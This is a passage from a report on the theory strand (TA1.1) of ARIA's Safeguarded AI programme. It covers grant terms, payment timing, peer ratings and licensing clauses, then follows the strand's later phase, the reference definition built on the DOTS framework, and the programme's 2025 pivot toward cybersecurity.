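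Theory is cheaper because it mostly needs people's time, and £246,000 a year pays for a small group of mathematicians. ARIA could fund 22 of these groups for less than a third of what it had set aside for machine learning. If the theory had to come first, as ARIA believed, it was sensible to back many approaches, and the extra £2 million was probably easier to justify for theory than for any other part of the programme.

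## The terms of the grant, and what happened when it ended

Dalrymple said only that he expected the TA1.1 awards to use ARIA's agreement for basic research. ARIA's general guidance gave universities and individuals other templates, so some teams may have signed a different agreement.

ARIA's basic research template, the *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2023), is 29 pages long and contains a short offer letter, general conditions and commercial terms. The letter has a space for agreed amendments, which override the standard conditions, so a signed agreement could differ from the template in any of the ways below.

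ARIA defined basic research as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge, with no particular application in view. It relied on this definition to comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which limits how public bodies may support businesses. TA1.1 fits the definition a little awkwardly, since ARIA wanted the theory for software that might one day help to run a power grid, but the template allows research that could later contribute to solving a recognised problem. A team had to tell ARIA promptly if it planned any concrete step towards commercial use during the project. If subsidy law required it, ARIA would stop paying and could reclaim what it had paid.

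### Claims, reports and peer ratings

ARIA paid in arrears, and a team had to document every cost it claimed. ARIA promised to pay within 30 days of approving a claim, but the template leaves the interval between claims blank. If claims were quarterly, a team with a £160,000 one-year project would incur about £40,000 of costs before it could submit its first claim. The table assumes even spending and payment two months after each quarter ends.

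| Time since the start | Spent | Received | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £40,000 | £0 | £40,000 |
| 5 months, just before the first payment | £66,667 | £0 | £66,667 |
| 6 months | £80,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| 8 months, just before the second payment | £106,667 | £40,000 | £66,667 |
| 12 months | £160,000 | £120,000 | £40,000 |

A university can easily cover a gap like this, but an independent researcher on these terms might work for five months before receiving any money. Monthly claims with the same delay would reduce the largest gap to £40,000. ARIA may have allowed monthly claims in some cases, since its payments to the Glasgow Lab in February and March 2025 were each close to one month's share of the grant.

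Dalrymple promised "light touch" quarterly reports on progress and costs, but the template required more. Teams had to send ARIA a statement certified by an independent accountant or auditor within six months of the end of each financial year, and again after the project ended. A project that ran from September 2024 to August 2025 would need two of these statements, because the financial year ended in March. This was a heavy requirement for a grant of about £50,000. Teams also had to keep their financial records for seven years after the funding ended, and ARIA could audit them at any time until then.

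Dalrymple wanted the teams to spend much of their time at the quarterly meetings looking for ways to adjust their mathematics so that one team's results could feed into another's. Later they were to help the applications teams formalise test problems and help the software teams work out what to build.

Twice a year, ARIA would survey Creators confidentially to learn whether each team's results were useful to the others, whether the team used the others' results, and how collaborative its peers found it. ARIA would also consider whether people outside the programme were excited about the work.

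Dalrymple hoped that these measures together would approximate each team's Shapley value, a way to divide the credit for joint work. A team's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every order in which the teams could have joined. Suppose a modelling language and a proof checker are worthless separately but worth £10 million together. Whichever comes second adds the full £10 million, and each comes second in half the orders, so each gets £5 million of the credit. Counting published papers would not show that the two depend on each other.

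A weakness of the survey was that the teams rating one another would also be competing for money in the second phase. Confidentiality makes it easier for teams to give honest ratings, but also to mark down their rivals.

### Changing the problem, or leaving the project

Dalrymple accepted that a theory team might find its problem badly posed or too hard, and that it should then try a different one. The team had to discuss the change with him, and probably with other teams. The template also required ARIA's written agreement in advance. When ARIA wanted to change the work or the size of the grant, the team could not unreasonably refuse, but the clause does not require the same of ARIA when the team wants a change.

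After each review, ARIA could let the project continue, raise or cut the grant, redefine the expected results, require the team to improve its performance, or end the agreement. In deciding, it had to take the team's views into account. Either side could also leave at any time, without giving a reason, on 60 days' notice.

On paper, both sides had the same right to end the grant, but the consequences were unequal. If a university hired a researcher for a year and ARIA gave notice after four months, the funding would stop after about six, and the university would have to pay any redundancy costs. The template lets a team keep money it has already received to cover costs it cannot cancel, but a team paid in arrears would rarely have any left.

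This made some of ARIA's more generous offers riskier to accept. A professor who hands over a year's teaching to work mainly on an ARIA project can't easily take it back at 60 days' notice, and an early-career researcher leading a project may have no other salary.

If a named researcher left or moved to another organisation, the team had 60 days to nominate a successor or agree to transfer the grant. ARIA had to approve the successor or the transfer. The transfer option was useful for early-career leaders, who change universities more often than professors do.

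ARIA had good reason to want to be able to stop funding speculative research early, but its possible loss on a one-year grant was already small. One more month's notice would have cost it about £22,000 on an average TA1.1 project, which seems a fair price for making it safer for researchers to commit most of their time.

### Open licences and patent clauses

The call required teams to publish texts under a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC-BY), which lets anyone copy and adapt them if they credit the author. They had to release software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, so that users could choose between them. Both let people modify the software and sell products that contain it. If a team patented something, it had to make a non-aggression pledge, a public promise not to use the patent against others.

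| Subject | TA1.1 call | Basic research template |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Open licences for texts and software | Publish or report publicly within 18 months of the end of funding, with some exceptions |
| Patents | Non-aggression pledge | Manage results professionally, which may include patenting; give ARIA at least 30 days' notice before dropping a patent |
| Notice before publication | None mentioned | 30 days where practicable, and at least 48 hours |
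| Commercial use | Open to anyone under the licences | Fees to ARIA for some commercial use by non-UK organisations |

Much of this is compatible with open licensing. Under the template, a team owned its Foreground IP, the intellectual property in the project's results, so it could license the results openly. The main fee for licensing to a foreign company was 25% on top of whatever the team received, so it was zero if the team gave the licence away.

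Other clauses are harder to combine with open licensing. Programmers often update open-source software several times a day, so giving ARIA 48 hours' notice of every change would be impractical. ARIA also counted any licence as commercial unless it was for research or evaluation, so the MIT licence would count as commercial. Under a commercial licence, the team had to ensure that UK government bodies could buy the resulting products at prices no higher than other customers paid, but the MIT licence doesn't impose that condition on people who use the software.

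The royalties could also put teams abroad at an odd disadvantage. If a foreign Creator used its own results to make a medium-margin product and sold it for £100, it would owe ARIA 25p, while a competitor that built the same product from the openly licensed code would owe nothing.

Agreed amendments could have removed all these conflicts. Either way, ARIA kept the principle of openness. Ammann wrote in the programme's second thesis in May 2026 that TA1 work was open-source or permissively licensed "by default", which is slightly weaker wording than the call's requirement.

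### The second phase

Dalrymple planned to decide in March 2025 whether to fund a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, with an estimated £1.9 million. The existing teams would have to submit new proposals, and ARIA would invite newcomers to compete with them. In November 2026, the 2024 call was still the only theory call in ARIA's archive for the programme, so this open competition probably never took place.

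The theory work did continue. In August 2026 ARIA's list of the teams Dalrymple had selected marked 15 of the 22 projects as active and seven as closed. The closed projects were Yoshida's at Oxford, the two at UCL, the one at Edinburgh, and those at ALTER, the Glasgow Lab and Hashberg.

Nearly all the original grants were for 12 months, so most of the 15 active teams had presumably received more time, more money or both. ARIA's spending files show this only for Topos, whose two grants ARIA increased by about £2.1 million, more than it had planned to spend on the entire second phase. However, the files omit any extension worth half of the original grant or less. The Phase 2 budget of £1.9 million, divided equally among 15 teams, would be about £127,000 each, slightly less than half of the average first grant, so ARIA could have spent the whole budget this way with almost none of it appearing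 in the files.

An active project was not necessarily part of the main work. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, Baez's account from November 2025 of how most teams had been left to follow their own interests, the main project now had three parts:

- a "categorical core", software for programming with concepts from category theory, which Amar Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others would probably build
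- the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), a general framework for building systems out of smaller parts, developed by David Jaz Myers
- example applications, including one by Jade Master on coloured Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens carrying data move through a process

Baez was an outsider who had talked to several participants, and he apologised for any errors. Master had co-led the Glasgow Lab project, which ARIA marked as closed. If Baez was right about Master, ARIA's labels are a better guide to what happened to the grants than to what happened to the people who worked on them.

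DOTS describes systems separately from the interfaces through which they connect. A model of one power grid might expose only the flow on the lines that cross its border, and any other model with a matching interface could then be attached there. Two grids that are stable separately may become unstable once they are connected, so the behaviour of the whole does not always follow from the behaviour of the parts. Researchers therefore look for conditions under which it does, which an engineer would need to know to combine safety proofs.

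DOTS seems to have been chosen early. Corfield (2025), one of the funded independent researchers, put DOTS "at the centre of our approach" in a talk, *Category-theoretic systems theory*, on 3 February, a month before the Phase 2 decision was due. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, reported that 50 category theorists and software engineers were meeting in Bristol that August. Matteo Capucci, the other independent researcher, commented there that much of the work combined existing methods, including model checking, probabilistic languages and Baez's mathematics of composition, and that the innovative part was mostly "doing all of it at once".

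### The programme changes direction

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying that AI models had for a year been improving faster than he expected. He had come to think that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay a specialist team to develop. He would probably have selected nobody for the £18 million award, so ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed.

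ARIA moved the £18 million to TA1. That was more than three times what it had committed to theory in 2024, but TA1 also covered software, user interfaces and social questions. Ammann's thesis gives no separate figure for theory. Ammann also gave a political reason for the change. The original plan had aimed for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, and this now looked less likely to come in time.

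In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said his plan had assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use a safe method. He no longer thought this was feasible, partly because of China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. He now expected the tools to help well-behaved AI systems prove things to one another and cooperate against dangerous ones.

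By then Dalrymple had become the programme's technical adviser and Ammann its Programme Director. ARIA announced that the handover did not change the TA1 Creators' contracts, funding or objectives. This is consistent with Baez's account, since the changes he described came months earlier.

The theory's aim changed little. Ammann still wanted a common foundation in which experts could combine discrete and continuous systems, whether or not the odds were known, and she kept the comparison with Codd's relational model. The main difference was that the expected users were now mostly AI agents.

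The first applications changed much more. ARIA dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The switch made the theory less urgent, because years before TA1.1 existed, an American military research programme called HACMS had used formal methods to build software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. A firewall also requires much less of the mathematics of continuous change and uncertain probabilities than a power grid does.

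The new theory should matter more if the programme returns to physical systems, as Ammann hoped it would. But the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, which is also when Dalrymple expected the first useful tools for world modelling.

### The lead authors and the reference definition

ARIA had intended the role of lead author for one person, but at least two shared it. Myers had to integrate all the teams' formalisms, which Baez called "a huge job". The profile *Sophie Libkind*, on the website of the research training programme MATS, describes Libkind as co-leading TA1.1 with Myers. Both have worked at Topos, which helps to explain why Topos's grants grew so much.

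Concentrating on DOTS made the work easier, because a small group could develop one framework and the other projects no longer had to fit into it. This was probably the only way to finish a definition by 2026, but it meant giving up much of the integration ARIA originally wanted.

Baez said that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole system by September 2026. This was evidently the reference definition that the call had promised. Dalrymple said in his Cognitive Revolution interview that it would be hundreds of pages long and come out in September, and that the work was going well.

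Some related work is already public. A programme notebook from the software research lab Ink & Switch presents a modelling language based on Petri nets, with examples including an industrial gas supply chain and a truck fleet. It also introduces alifib, an experimental programming language and proof assistant whose programs are diagrams.

The definition may be late. In August 2026 ARIA still described it as the "intended output" of TA1.1. In November, two months after the planned date, ARIA's Safeguarded AI page covered the cybersecurity projects and the revised programme thesis but did not mention a finished definition. The authors may have published it elsewhere.
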